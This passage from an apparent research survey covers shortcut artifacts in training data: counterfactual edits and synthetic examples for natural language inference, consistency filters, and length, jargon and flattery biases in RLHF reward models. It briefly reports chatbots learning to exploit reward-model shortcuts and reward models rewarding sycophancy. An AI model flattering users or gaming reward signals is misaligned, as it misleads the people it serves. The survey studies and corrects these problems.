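Checking the edits does seem to help. In *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), which deals with opinions about one aspect of a product or service, a model trained without edits scored 62.8% on edited test pairs. Edits from a plain prompt raised this to 68.7%, and validated edits raised it to 74.6%. As with the December 2025 pipeline, most of the gain was on edited text, and accuracy on ordinary test data rose only from 87.2% to 88.4%.

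*CoBA* (2025) has a language model break a text into short statements, each linking a subject to an object, then builds new text from them instead of editing the original. The new text is meant to counter several biases at once, including gender bias. It does not have to stay close to the original, so the method loses the main advantage of minimal edits, which is that they change only the relevant words.

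## Generating new training examples

An edited example repeats most of its original, so editing adds little variety to a dataset. A language model can also write new examples, as many as a developer wants and with any label requested. But a model that learned to write examples from a biased dataset will tend to reproduce that dataset's artifacts, and some of its examples will have the wrong label.

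### A generator trained to avoid artifacts

Wu and colleagues built a pipeline that supplies their z-filter with new sentence pairs. For SNLI, the steps are:

1. Fine-tune GPT-2 on the dataset, with each example written as premise, label, hypothesis. The model learns to continue a premise and a label with a suitable hypothesis.
2. During this training, also penalise GPT-2 for giving a high probability to a hypothesis that follows the wrong label.
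3. Run the z-filter on the original dataset. Train GPT-2 further to imitate the pairs that pass and to avoid the biased words in those that fail.
4. Let GPT-2 write 5 million pairs.
5. Show the pairs to a RoBERTa-large classifier trained on the original dataset, and keep only those whose intended label it gives a probability above 0.95.
6. Run the z-filter on what is left and merge the result with the original data.

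The penalty for wrong labels is there because plain fine-tuning often produced hypotheses that did not fit their label. For each training pair, the researchers swapped the correct label l for a wrong one, l′, and added this loss:

L = −Σ log(1 − p(word | l′, premise, earlier words))

The sum runs over the words of the hypothesis. For example, the premise "A boy in a large pool" and the hypothesis "Nobody is in a pool" might have their label changed from contradiction to entailment. If GPT-2 gives "Nobody" a probability of 0.2 after this false label, the word adds 0.22 to the loss, but at 0.01 it adds only 0.01. Training therefore pushes GPT-2 to make the hypothesis depend on the label.

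The training against artifacts uses a similar penalty, but only on the words that make up a biased feature. From a rejected contradiction that contains "nobody", GPT-2 learns to avoid "nobody" and to imitate the other words as usual. Penalising every word would have taught it to avoid good ones and led to ungrammatical text. If the biased feature is a property of the whole hypothesis, such as its length, the penalty applies to all its words.

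Wu and colleagues merged the synthetic pairs with SNLI in three ways, and trained BERT on each version:

| Training set | Pairs kept from SNLI | Starting point for filtering the synthetic pairs | Total pairs | SNLI | SNLI-hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI alone | All | | 549,000 | 90.5% | 80.3% |
| Augmentation | All | All of SNLI | 1,142,000 | 90.7% | 81.8% |
| Parallel | Those that pass the filter | An empty set | 933,000 | 88.1% | 82.8% |
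| Sequential | Those that pass the filter | The filtered SNLI | 928,000 | 88.1% | 82.8% |

Augmentation can only dilute SNLI's artifacts, because it keeps every original pair. The other two versions remove most of SNLI, which improves results on the hard examples but lowers the score on the ordinary test by more than two points. Some of that loss is expected, because a model can use the artifacts to score higher on that test.

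Product-of-experts, a training method that needs no new data, did equally well. Trained on the unchanged SNLI, it scored 82.9% on SNLI-hard and still reached 90.3% on the ordinary test. Combining it with the sequential dataset raised the SNLI-hard score to 84.5%, the best result for BERT in the study, but lowered the ordinary test score to 87.7%. The product-of-experts figures come from single runs.

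### Why an unguided generator repeats the bias

Plain fine-tuning trains GPT-2 to match the frequencies in its training data. "Nobody is" occurs in SNLI only in contradictions, so GPT-2 learns to write it after the label "contradiction" and rarely after any other label. If GPT-2 copied SNLI's frequencies exactly in a synthetic set of the same size, the two sets together would contain twice as many uses of the phrase, all in contradictions, and its z-statistic would rise from about 60 to about 84.

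In this case the evidence for the correlation grows while the correlation stays the same. The correlation becomes stronger if GPT-2 favours typical phrasings over unusual ones, or if the classifier in step 5 rejects the unusual ones. Both may have happened. The z-filter rejected a larger share of the unguided output than of SNLI, but it ran only on pairs the classifier had already approved, so these figures cannot distinguish the two causes.

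Wu and colleagues found that adding unguided pairs did not reduce accuracy. BERT trained on SNLI plus about 3.2 million unguided pairs scored 80.8% on SNLI-hard, half a point higher than without them. With the total fixed at 1,142,000 pairs, BERT scored 80.9% with unguided pairs, 81.5% with pairs from the guided generator, and 81.8% when those guided pairs had also passed the z-filter. Each successive gain is small compared with the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.5 points.

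The classifier made a much larger difference. BERT trained only on 549,000 synthetic pairs scored 88.6% on SNLI and 80.4% on SNLI-hard, almost the same as with real data. Without the classifier's check, the scores were 75.4% and 76.1%. Most of the pipeline's benefit seems to come from correct labels.

### Results on other tests

The team repeated the procedure on MNLI and trained larger models on the augmented version. Each cell gives accuracy with the original data and then with the augmented data:

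| Model | MNLI-hard | HANS | Adversarial suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 76.4% → 79.0% | 54.4% → 62.6% | 71.2% → 74.3% |
| RoBERTa-base | 81.7% → 83.1% | 71.2% → 76.2% | 77.6% → 79.9% |
| RoBERTa-large | 85.4% → 85.7% | 75.7% → 78.7% | 80.9% → 81.9% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 86.4% → 86.4% | 76.3% → 79.1% | 81.9% → 83.2% |

Stronger models gained less, and the largest two gained almost nothing on MNLI-hard. With ordinary training, BERT scored highest on HANS with the sequential version, at 67.7%, but results varied a lot between runs (standard deviation of 3.5 points). Product-of-experts training on the augmented version reached 68.8% in a single run.

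The adversarial suite's score is the average of seven tests, which include word-level inference, swapped premises and hypotheses, and distractions such as spelling errors. With the sequential version, BERT's average rose by 4.2 points to 75.4%. Nearly half of that gain came from HANS, one of the seven tests, while the score on the distractions hardly changed. In earlier work, adding copies of the training pairs with premise and hypothesis swapped had reached 73.6% with far fewer resources.

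The hard test sets test for reliance on the hypothesis alone, and HANS tests for reliance on word overlap. The z-filter's list of features included both cues. The gains therefore show that the pipeline weakens cues someone has named, but they are weaker evidence that it reduces other cues.

### Artifacts in text by large language models

GPT-2 learned SNLI's habits from SNLI. A large language model can write sentence pairs from instructions alone, without any training on the dataset, so it might be free of them. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, tested this by giving GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B the instructions that SNLI's crowd workers had received. Each model wrote three hypotheses for a third of SNLI's premises, which made 133,629 training pairs per model. The researchers then trained hypothesis-only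 BERT classifiers on each set, and on an equally large part of SNLI, and tested every classifier on every set:

| Classifier trained on | Tested on SNLI | Tested on Llama 2 | Tested on Mistral | Tested on GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 72% | 70% | 65% | 88% |
| Llama 2 | 58% | 91% | 70% | 81% |
| Mistral | 51% | 77% | 86% | 72% |
| GPT-4 | 65% | 73% | 68% | 96% |

The classifiers labeled 86% to 96% of the machine-written hypotheses correctly without seeing a premise when they were tested on the same source they were trained on. GPT-4's labels were the easiest to guess this way but also the most accurate, so checking labels for accuracy will not reveal the problem. When the researchers checked 300 pairs from each source by hand, they agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of SNLI's.

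Repetition explains much of the shortcut problem in the machine-written sets. "Swimming in a pool" occurs in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's contradictions, over a fifth of the total. Mistral used "sitting on a bench" about as often. A simple classifier using only ten words exceeded 60% accuracy on each machine-written set but barely beat guessing on SNLI.

The prompt is one source of these patterns, since several of the words that give away the label appear in its examples. They include "There" in GPT-4's entailments, "Someone" in Llama's neutral hypotheses and "couch" in Mistral's contradictions. "Someone" was an extreme case, as all 4,092 of its uses were in neutral hypotheses. Parmar and colleagues found a similar instruction bias in human annotators. The study of these models used a single prompt, so its results don't show how much a different one would have reduced the artifacts.

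Many cues are specific to one model, since the classifier trained on GPT-4's data dropped from 96% accuracy to about 70% on the other two models' hypotheses. As with human annotators, mixing several generators should cancel some of these individual cues but not the shared ones. All three models used "outdoors" mainly in entailments, and even the classifier trained on SNLI predicted 88% of GPT-4's labels correctly.

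GPT-4 might have copied SNLI from its training data. The researchers compared hypotheses written for the same premise and label, and found that GPT-4's had few words in common with SNLI's, which rules out wholesale copying. A simpler explanation is that people and models find the same easy solutions to the same task. Someone swimming in a pool can't be doing most of the things described in photo captions, so a hypothesis that someone is swimming contradicts nearly any premise. The models also answered each prompt separately, with no record of the phrases they had already used, whereas the crowd workers' instructions advised against reusing a sentence. Tasks without such stock answers may produce fewer artifacts.

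In a longer version of the study, *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), the same researchers looked for stereotypes. The words most closely associated with "woman" in GPT-4's hypotheses included "oven", "cookies" and "baking", and those for "man" included "mowing" and "suit". SNLI has similar associations. They found no clear pattern for race, perhaps because the models mentioned it much less often than people did. They did not test how much the hypothesis-only artifacts would harm a model that reads both sentences, and they say the effect is unclear.

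### Prompts for more variety

The three generators date from 2023, but repetition remains a problem. *Evaluating CxG Generalisation in LLMs via Construction-Based NLI Fine Tuning* (2025) reports a manual check of 100 synthetic inference pairs built around particular grammatical constructions. The label was correct in 94 of them, but the hypotheses were repetitive and sometimes differed by only one word.

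Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026), in *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, tested whether better prompts help. They had open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters write training data for sentiment, emotion and two grammatical tasks, using four prompts:

- a plain description of the task
- the description plus two human-written examples
- the description plus easy, ambiguous and hard examples, as defined by dataset cartography
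- the same examples plus an explicit request for ambiguous ones

The prompt had no consistent effect on how easy the resulting examples were to learn. For the sentiment and emotion tasks, synthetic examples were mostly easier to learn than human ones. Giveaway words would have this effect, but the study did not test for them.

Training on the synthetic data also produced much lower accuracy. When RoBERTa-large rated film-review sentences on a five-point scale, its accuracy was 58.1% after training on human data and 38.3% to 43.0% after training on synthetic sets. On Yelp reviews, it was 57.1% with human data and 37.6% to 44.1% with synthetic sets. Wrong labels could explain part of the gap, since the difference between "positive" and "very positive" is subjective and nobody checked the generators' labels against human judgment.

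Near-duplicates were so common that Lago and colleagues often had to generate 3 to 25 times as many examples as they needed. Such duplication makes synthetic data more expensive to produce and makes the number of examples a poor measure of how much a set covers.

Other researchers vary what the prompt asks for. *Explainable Semantic Text Relations* (2025) reviews related work, including GNLI, a dataset for which Hosseini and colleagues had language models write premises and hypotheses in many domains. Training on it significantly improved results on unfamiliar domains. *Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) reports that specifying attributes of each example in the prompt still left the data less diverse than real data. It therefore tests requesting several examples per prompt and rewriting the prompt automatically. *What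 Matters in LLM-generated Data* (2025) changes the number of seed topics or replaces some examples with paraphrases of others to measure how diversity affects fine-tuning.

However, examples can be varied but unbalanced. A generator could contradict captions in many different ways and still use "not" in most of them.

### People who revise machine-written examples

Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *WANLI*, divided the work between GPT-3 and crowd workers. They started from MNLI and a RoBERTa-large model trained on it, and proceeded in four stages:

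1. Pick a seed example from the 25% of MNLI that is most ambiguous for RoBERTa. Add the four examples with the same label whose embeddings are closest to it. These tend to require similar reasoning even when their topics differ.
2. Show all five to GPT-3 and have it write new examples of the same kind.
3. Keep the half of the new examples on which RoBERTa wavered most during training.
4. Have two crowd workers label each example. They may also revise or discard it.

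In one seed example, the premise is that each part has a 5 percent probability of being free of defects, and the hypothesis is that each has a 95 percent chance of a defect. From this group, GPT-3 generated the premise "1 percent of the seats were vacant" and the hypothesis "99 percent of the seats were occupied". The new example uses the same reasoning, that two shares add up to 100 percent, with entirely new content.

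Stage 3 needs a measure of ambiguity for examples that were never in the training set and have no confirmed label. The researchers ran each new example through the copies of RoBERTa saved after every epoch, calculated the standard deviation of the probability for each of the three labels, and took the largest:

σ = max over labels y of SD(p₁(y), p₂(y), …, p_E(y))

Here p₁ to p_E are the model's predictions after each of E epochs.

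The final dataset has 107,885 examples, and people revised only 3.54% of them. In pilot studies, workers with more freedom to revise often reintroduced the familiar artifacts. Human labels were still essential, because a fully automatic pipeline would have kept the intended labels and taught a model many errors. The seeds were evenly spread over the three labels, but only 15% of the examples were contradictions after human labelling, because GPT-3 often failed to write a contradiction when shown five of them.

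Liu and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on WANLI, on MNLI, and on the augmented version of MNLI that Wu and colleagues had made:

| Test | MNLI (393,000) | Augmented MNLI (754,000) | WANLI (103,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | 78.1% | 80.5% | 89.3% |
| ANLI | 32.4% | 33.4% | 41.1% |
| Handwritten diagnostics | 68.5% | 66.4% | 72.7% |
| Pronoun puzzles | 56.1% | 55.5% | 67.3% |
| Fact-checking claims | 68.3% | 68.7% | 70.1% |
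| Four BIG-Bench tasks | 64.7% | 66.1% | 85.2% |

Training on WANLI gave better results than training on MNLI on all eight outside tests, with about a quarter of the examples. The augmented MNLI improved results on HANS, as Wu and colleagues had found, and raised accuracy by five points on a test of whether a sentence answers a question. It made little difference on most of the other tests and did worse on the diagnostics. Adding MNLI to WANLI lowered most of the scores.

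It is less clear which stage produced the gain. Testing the stages separately would have required a new annotated dataset for each variant, which the team could not afford. *Dataset Cartography* had shown that ambiguous examples written by people improve results on outside tests, so some of the gain may come from selecting ambiguous examples rather than from GPT-3.

WANLI has fewer of the known artifacts but some new ones. With balanced labels and equal sizes, a hypothesis-only classifier scored 41.6% on WANLI and 49.6% on MNLI. But a classifier that saw only the premises scored 42.9% on WANLI. Such a classifier couldn't beat chance on MNLI, where each premise appears with all three labels. Words such as "second" and "was" also correlate with a label in WANLI for no obvious reason, which makes these artifacts harder to anticipate than those that come from annotators' habits.

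### Synthetic examples for rare groups

Where a shortcut is already known, developers can generate only the missing combinations. In MNLI's training data, for instance, very few entailments contain a negation word. Synthetic oversampling divides the data into groups by label and suspect feature, then adds machine-made examples until every group is as large as the largest. Nakada, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Synthetic Oversampling and Augmentation*, analyse when this works. If the largest group has 600 examples and another has 100, the smaller one needs 500 synthetic examples. Its imbalance ratio is

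ρ = (600 − 100) / 600 = 0.83

which is also the share of the enlarged group that is synthetic.

They compare the resulting model with an ideal one trained on unlimited, balanced real data. In simplified form, the difference in a group's expected loss is at most of the order of

B + 1/√n

where n is the size of the largest group and B measures how far the synthetic examples would pull the model away from what real ones would teach it. More real data shrinks the second term. It does nothing for B unless it also improves the generator, and the higher the imbalance ratios, the more B counts. If a generator writes all its entailments with "never" in the same way, a thousand more of them won't help.

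Nakada and colleagues also prove that a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, can in principle produce examples whose error shrinks exponentially with the number of real examples in its prompt. The proof shows that a suitable transformer exists, but not that training will produce it.

Their experiments use tabular data converted into sentences for GPT-2, not ordinary text. One task is to predict which hospital patients will be readmitted, with gender as the misleading feature. With 600 patients in the majority group and 100 in the minority, the loss on the minority group was 3.66 without oversampling, 3.36 with repeated real examples, 2.69 with the best standard method for interpolating between real examples, and 0.95 with examples generated by GPT-2.

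This comparison favours GPT-2, because the researchers fine-tuned it on the whole training set of about 71,000 patients, while the other methods used only the small sample. The synthetic examples evidently made the classifier less confident in its wrong answers, but its loss was still higher than the 0.69 it would have had by answering 50% for every patient. Adding synthetic examples to all groups improved results further, though not to the level reached with the full set of real data.

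### Filters that reject the correction

Nearly all these methods need some way to discard bad examples, and the cheapest is the one in Wu and colleagues' step 5, often called consistency filtering. A classifier trained on the original data checks whether each new example deserves its label. But if that classifier has learned the shortcut, it will doubt the very examples that contradict it. Here are three pairs with invented probabilities:

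| Premise | Hypothesis | Intended label | Classifier's probability for it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A band plays on a stage | Nobody is playing music | Contradiction | 0.99 | Keep |
| The stage is empty | Nobody is on the stage | Entailment | 0.70 | Reject |
| The beach is deserted | Nobody is on the beach | Contradiction | 0.96 | Keep |

The second pair is correct and would weaken the link between "nobody" and contradiction. The classifier gives its label the highest probability, but that probability is too low for the pair to be kept. The third pair has the wrong label and passes because the shortcut predicts that same label. A z-filter would later remove many pairs like the first and third, but it can't restore the second.

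Wu and colleagues report that the rejected pairs were mostly ungrammatical or mislabelled, but do not say how many were valid counterexamples. Their results give a rough idea of how many valid pairs the filter could reject. RoBERTa-large, the model behind the filter, scores 83.6% on SNLI-hard after training on SNLI. If these test pairs had been synthetic, the filter would have rejected at least the other 16%, plus every pair that the model got right with a probability of 0.95 or less. The filter therefore keeps many hard examples, which is why the pipeline works. A BERT model trained on the output can catch up with RoBERTa, but its training data includes few examples of what RoBERTa gets wrong.

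A lower threshold would save more counterexamples but admit more errors. WANLI's filter goes further and nearly reverses the rule, keeping the examples that its classifier is least sure about. This works only because people label them all afterwards. Two workers labeled each of the 118,724 examples, which took over 237,000 judgments.

Theoretical work on model collapse, the decline of models trained repeatedly on their own output, describes the same trade-off. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) study a linear model that generates data and retrains on the points a verifier accepts. The verifier accepts points close to its own estimate of the right answer. This filtering reduces random error but pulls the model towards the verifier's estimate, so early rounds can help even if the verifier is somewhat wrong. Over repeated rounds, the model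 converges on the verifier's estimate, including its errors. A stricter verifier changes only the speed of convergence.

*Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) reports matching simulations, in which data selected by a perfect verifier was as good as clean data and weaker verifiers generally gave worse results. Both papers derive their theory for settings far simpler than natural language inference, though they also report experiments on news summarisation. Wu and colleagues filtered only once, but the theory suggests that training the next filter on the filtered data will not remove the first filter's bias.

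A checker that never trained on the dataset avoids this circularity. Large language models are an obvious choice, but they have shortcuts of their own. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) examines what they do when a text lacks the information they are supposed to label. One model was 17.0 percentage points more likely to fill in a remembered occupation when the person in the text had a famous name than when the name was invented, and 14.9 points more likely to fill in a remembered age. Instructions that promised rewards or threatened evaluation made this worse. Hiding the names removed the shortcut but caused problems when the model had to label gender, because a name can be legitimate evidence of gender.

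## Shortcuts in the preference data that train reward models

A question such as "What are the health benefits of regular exercise?" has many good answers, so chatbot developers usually ask raters which of two answers is better instead of labeling a single answer correct. The prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected one form a preference pair. Developers use these pairs to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

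Chosen answers tend to differ from rejected ones in several ways at once. They may be more accurate, but also longer, more confident, full of bullet points or quicker to agree with the user. A reward model can learn to treat any of these features as a sign of quality, and the chatbot will then learn to produce more of whatever the reward model scores highly.

### How length comes to stand for quality

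Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula for the probability that raters choose answer y₁ over answer y₂ to a prompt x:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

The training loss for a pair of answers is −log σ(d), where d is the reward model's score for the chosen answer minus its score for the rejected one. If the chosen answer scores one point higher, the loss is 0.31, and if it scores one point lower, the loss is 1.31. The model can therefore reduce the loss by using any feature that usually separates chosen answers from rejected ones, whether or not the raters cared about it.

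Suppose the longer answer wins 650 of 1,000 pairs. A rule that always picks the longer answer is then 65% accurate. A reward model that uses only length can lower its average loss from 0.693 to 0.647 by adding log(0.65/0.35), or 0.62 points, to the longer answer's score. To bring the rule's accuracy down to 50%, a developer could delete 300 of the 650 pairs that the longer answer won, leaving 350 of each kind. Adding 300 pairs in which the shorter answer wins would also work, giving 650 of each.

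Having equal numbers of longer and shorter winners may not be enough to prevent a length shortcut. If the longer winners exceed their rivals by 200 tokens and the shorter winners are only 10 tokens shorter, a reward model can ignore small differences in length and still improve its accuracy by favoring much longer responses. Balancing therefore has to account for the size of the difference.

### Removing pairs to balance length

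Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, balanced three preference datasets by length. They grouped answer pairs by length difference in steps of 10 tokens, then deleted pairs until the longer answer was preferred as often as the shorter one in each group. Before balancing, always picking the longer answer agreed with 55.7% of the labels in WebGPT (answers to general questions, with human preferences), 59.6% in Stack (technical answers ranked by upvotes) and 63.1% in RLCD (dialogues with machine-made preferences).

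They also tried random pairing, which generates new pairs without writing any text. In each new pair, a rejected answer wins against a chosen answer to a different prompt. The table shows how often each reward model agreed with held-out preferences and how strongly its scores correlated with length. The last two columns describe a Llama 7B chatbot after reinforcement learning, with win rates against the chatbot trained on the standard reward model:

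| Dataset | Method | Accuracy | Correlation with length | Answer length (tokens) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Standard | 61.5% | 0.72 | 230 | 50% |
| WebGPT | Balanced | 52.6% | −0.13 | no result | no result |
| WebGPT | Random pairing | 62.5% | 0.35 | 139 | 49% |
| Stack | Standard | 70.0% | 0.55 | 257 | 50% |
| Stack | Balanced | 61.9% | −0.09 | 148 | 57% |
| Stack | Random pairing | 72.6% | 0.37 | 256 | 58% |
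| RLCD | Standard | 80.0% | 0.67 | 94 | 50% |
| RLCD | Balanced | 73.1% | 0.62 | 82 | 44% |
| RLCD | Random pairing | 80.0% | 0.43 | 112 | 44% |

Modest imbalances in the data produced strong correlations with length in the reward models. Balancing removed the correlation on two datasets but led to a better chatbot only on Stack. On WebGPT, the balanced reward model barely beat guessing. Some of that drop in accuracy is expected, because the preferred answers in the held-out pairs still tended to be longer, but it also suggests that the standard model had learned little apart from length. Random pairing preserved the accuracy of all three reward models, but its benefit after reinforcement learning was as inconsistent as that of balancing.

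Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for approaching a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting chatbot beat the untrained one 56% of the time, compared with 58% for a chatbot trained with the real reward model. The answers were judged by language models instead of people, and those models may themselves prefer long answers.

They also used a version of dataset cartography to find the source of the bias. The reward models' confidence stayed low on most pairs, and the few pairs they learned easily mostly followed the length rule. However, removing about half the data to keep the low-confidence pairs reduced the accuracy of all three reward models, and the resulting chatbots were no better than the standard ones.

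### When a longer answer is better

Longer answers often contain more information. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that people often favour detailed explanations with supporting evidence, and that some users ask for long answers. It leaves open whether the ideal correlation between length and preference is zero.

Balancing a whole preference dataset by length can create a bias that wasn't there. Suppose half of 1,000 pairs come from prompts that call for detail, where raters prefer the longer answer 80% of the time, and half from simple questions, where they prefer it 50% of the time. The longer answer wins 65% of all pairs. Randomly deleting 300 of the 650 pairs it won balances the total, but it now wins about 68% of the pairs that call for detail and only 35% of those with simple questions. A reward model trained on the remaining pairs can learn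 to favor shorter answers when the question is simple, although the raters showed no such preference.

A developer could balance only the simple questions, but someone would have to decide which questions are simple. Word correlations in classification pose the same difficulty, because no one can identify the spurious ones by counting alone.

### Lists, jargon and refusals

Human judgments of edited answers can help with that decision. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had GPT-4o rewrite answers to exaggerate one of these features while keeping the rest as similar as possible, and asked three people to judge each of 100 pairs per feature. They then compared the majority verdicts with the choices of four reward models and three language models used as judges.

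On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. The rate was more than half for jargon and for vagueness, but only about 15% for lists, because people liked lists too. A reward model's preference for jargon therefore looks much more like a shortcut than its preference for lists, which may reflect what readers want.

All four reward models were trained on the same public preference dataset. In a sample of 2,500 of its pairs, when only one answer had a list, raters chose that answer 65.5% of the time. When only one had jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. The models therefore had a strong preference for jargon even though the imbalance in the data was fairly small, as with length in 2023.

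Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, looked for features that affect which answer people prefer, without choosing the features in advance. Their method finds recurring differences between paired answers, has a language model describe them, and estimates how each one affects the chance of winning when length is held constant. On LMArena, where users compare chatbots, headings, lists and bold type raised an answer's win rate by 19 percentage points, and refusing a request lowered it by 31. In HH-RLHF, an older dataset about helpful and harmless answers, expressing uncertainty or deflecting lowered the win rate by 14 points. A reward model could learn from these comparisons to favour confidence even when the chatbot doesn't know the answer.

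Movva and colleagues found the LMArena pairs in which users had most clearly preferred a harmful answer to a refusal, and reversed the labels of 1,000 of them. This raised the reward model's accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a separate test, from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%. The model's other scores hardly changed. The change therefore worked on new prompts, but the team did not train a chatbot with the new reward model. Reversing the labels also differs from removing a spurious correlation, because the researchers were overruling what these users apparently did want.

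The same study shows that people disagree about style. In Community Alignment, another of its datasets, annotators usually chose answers with bullet points over answers in paragraphs, but an estimated 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs. Balancing the data between lists and paragraphs would hide both preferences.

### Instructions for raters

Guidelines could have raters judge length by what the prompt requires. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a dataset of human preferences, does this with a five-point verbosity scale. On this scale, an answer of "yes" to a yes-or-no question is succinct, while one that also restates the question and explains the reason is verbose. Two answers of equal length can receive different ratings if their prompts differ.

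This seems sensible, but there are few controlled trials of rater guidelines, so nobody knows how much such wording reduces length bias. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that reward models improve substantially with verified preference data and clear annotation protocols, but it does not isolate the effect of the instructions. Even trained raters found many pairs too ambiguous or subjective to judge confidently.

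Instructions also cannot make up for a poor choice of answers, because raters can only express a preference about something that varies between the answers they see. Movva and colleagues compared the PRISM and Community Alignment datasets, whose annotators had received the same instruction to start conversations about values. The answers in PRISM came from 21 language models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to respond. In Community Alignment, one model wrote four answers with diverse values, and these differed more in content.

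Another option is to filter out raters who give highly inconsistent ratings. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) did this in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the majority verdict on harmfulness reversed for 18.6% of prompts, so the labels depend substantially on who provides them. However, consistent raters can still share a preference for long or flattering answers.

Language models now do much of this rating, and written principles do not reliably control them either. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), the open model Gemma compared answers under a set of principles that explicitly discourages sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. A reward model fitted to its choices still rewarded sycophancy. The paper proposes a constraint in training to prevent the reward model from giving positive weight to behaviour that developers consider undesirable.

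### Generated pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the biases with counterfactual pairs. They took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and kept the other answer as the preferred one. Further training on these pairs reduced the average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. Disagreement fell most for vagueness (22.8 points) and jargon (17.1 points), but only 3.4 points for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery.

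This design is likely to overcorrect. In every new pair, the rejected response has the added feature, so the reward model learns to penalise it. That is reasonable for vagueness but not for lists, which people liked. The improvement held on new prompts, and scores on RewardBench, a general test, stayed about the same, but the study did not optimise a chatbot against the corrected models.

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, did test their reward model this way. They started with 700,000 preference pairs, in about 60% of which the chosen answer was longer, and extended random pairing with two rules:

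- An answer written for the prompt beats an answer written for another prompt, even if raters had rejected the first and chosen the second.
- Two answers written for other prompts tie.

Under these rules, long and short answers should win about equally often in the new pairs, as should answers with and without bold type, emojis or any other feature that doesn't depend on the prompt. Nobody has to list these features first. The enlarged set still contains the original pairs, so the researchers overstate the result when they say that training on it removes the effect of such artifacts altogether. Each original pair yields eight new ones with a winner and six ties. Leaving out the ties, if the longer answer wins 60% of the original pairs and half of the new ones, it wins about 51% of the total.

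The team then scored half of the new pairs with an ordinary reward model and kept only those that it clearly got wrong or on which it had no clear preference. This is the opposite of using consistency filters that reject counterexamples, and it is safer here because the way the pairs were made determines their labels. On average, chosen answers were now slightly shorter than rejected ones.

The new reward model scored 84.2% on RewardBench, up from 80.6%. Its accuracy rose from 51.5% to 65.6% on difficult chat questions but fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on reasoning. The researchers then optimised Gemma 2 9B against both reward models. Best-of-N generates N answers and returns the one with the highest score. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the chatbot on pairs that the reward model has labelled. Win rates are against GPT-4 and include a statistical correction for length:

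| Optimisation | Win rate, ordinary → new | Characters per answer, ordinary → new |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 8 | 36.9% → 47.7% | 3,072 → 1,770 |
| Best of 64 | 40.5% → 62.8% | 2,992 → 1,770 |
| DPO | 33.5% → 52.5% | 2,416 → 1,723 |

These are some of the best results for repairing a reward model by changing its data, since the benefit grew when the chatbot had more answers to choose from. The ties contributed little, as the win rate after DPO was still 51.7% without them.

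Swapped answers mostly teach the reward model to recognise off-topic text, so they give it little practice in judging quality. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called *Crome* that adds such practice. A language model lists the qualities that matter for an answer, such as accuracy or clarity, and then rewrites the answer to improve or worsen one of them. Each rewrite is paired with the original, and the better of the two is labelled as preferred.

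A less accurate version may also turn out shorter, which would introduce a new artifact. The researchers therefore present many of the same answer pairs again with an unrelated question and label them as ties. For a tie, the loss is

−½ [ log σ(d) + log σ(−d) ]

which is lowest when both answers get the same score. The reward model thus learns to prefer the accurate answer only where accuracy is relevant to the question, and nobody has to name the features it should ignore. These are results on RewardBench for reward models built on Gemma 2 9B that compare two answers directly:

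| Category | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.9% | 97.1% | 97.5% |
| Difficult chat | 63.6% | 71.1% | 72.3% |
| Safety | 77.5% | 74.7% | 87.1% |
| Reasoning | 85.9% | 87.3% | 94.4% |
| Average | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |

With the Bradley-Terry formula, Crome's average advantage over RRM shrank to 2.0 points, and it did 3.3 points worse than RRM on difficult chat. Crome did better than RRM on most tests with paraphrased or padded text. When each reward model picked the best of 32 answers, GPT-4 preferred Crome's pick in 45.5% of cases and RRM's in 22.0%, with ties in the rest. Srivastava and colleagues did not train a chatbot against Crome, which would test its weaknesses harder than choosing among 32 answers does.

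Later work selects the data more carefully. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) picks ties by their estimated influence on the reward model's use of spurious features, rather than training on many ties. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reweights existing preference pairs. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) adds generated examples that exploit a reward model's weaknesses, and reports a more robust reward model and better chatbots after RLHF.

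### Agreement with the user

Swapping answers between prompts does little to reduce sycophancy. It can make a stock phrase like "You're absolutely right" equally common in preferred and rejected answers. But whether an answer agrees with the user depends on what the user said, and an answer from another conversation is off-topic, so it neither agrees nor disagrees.

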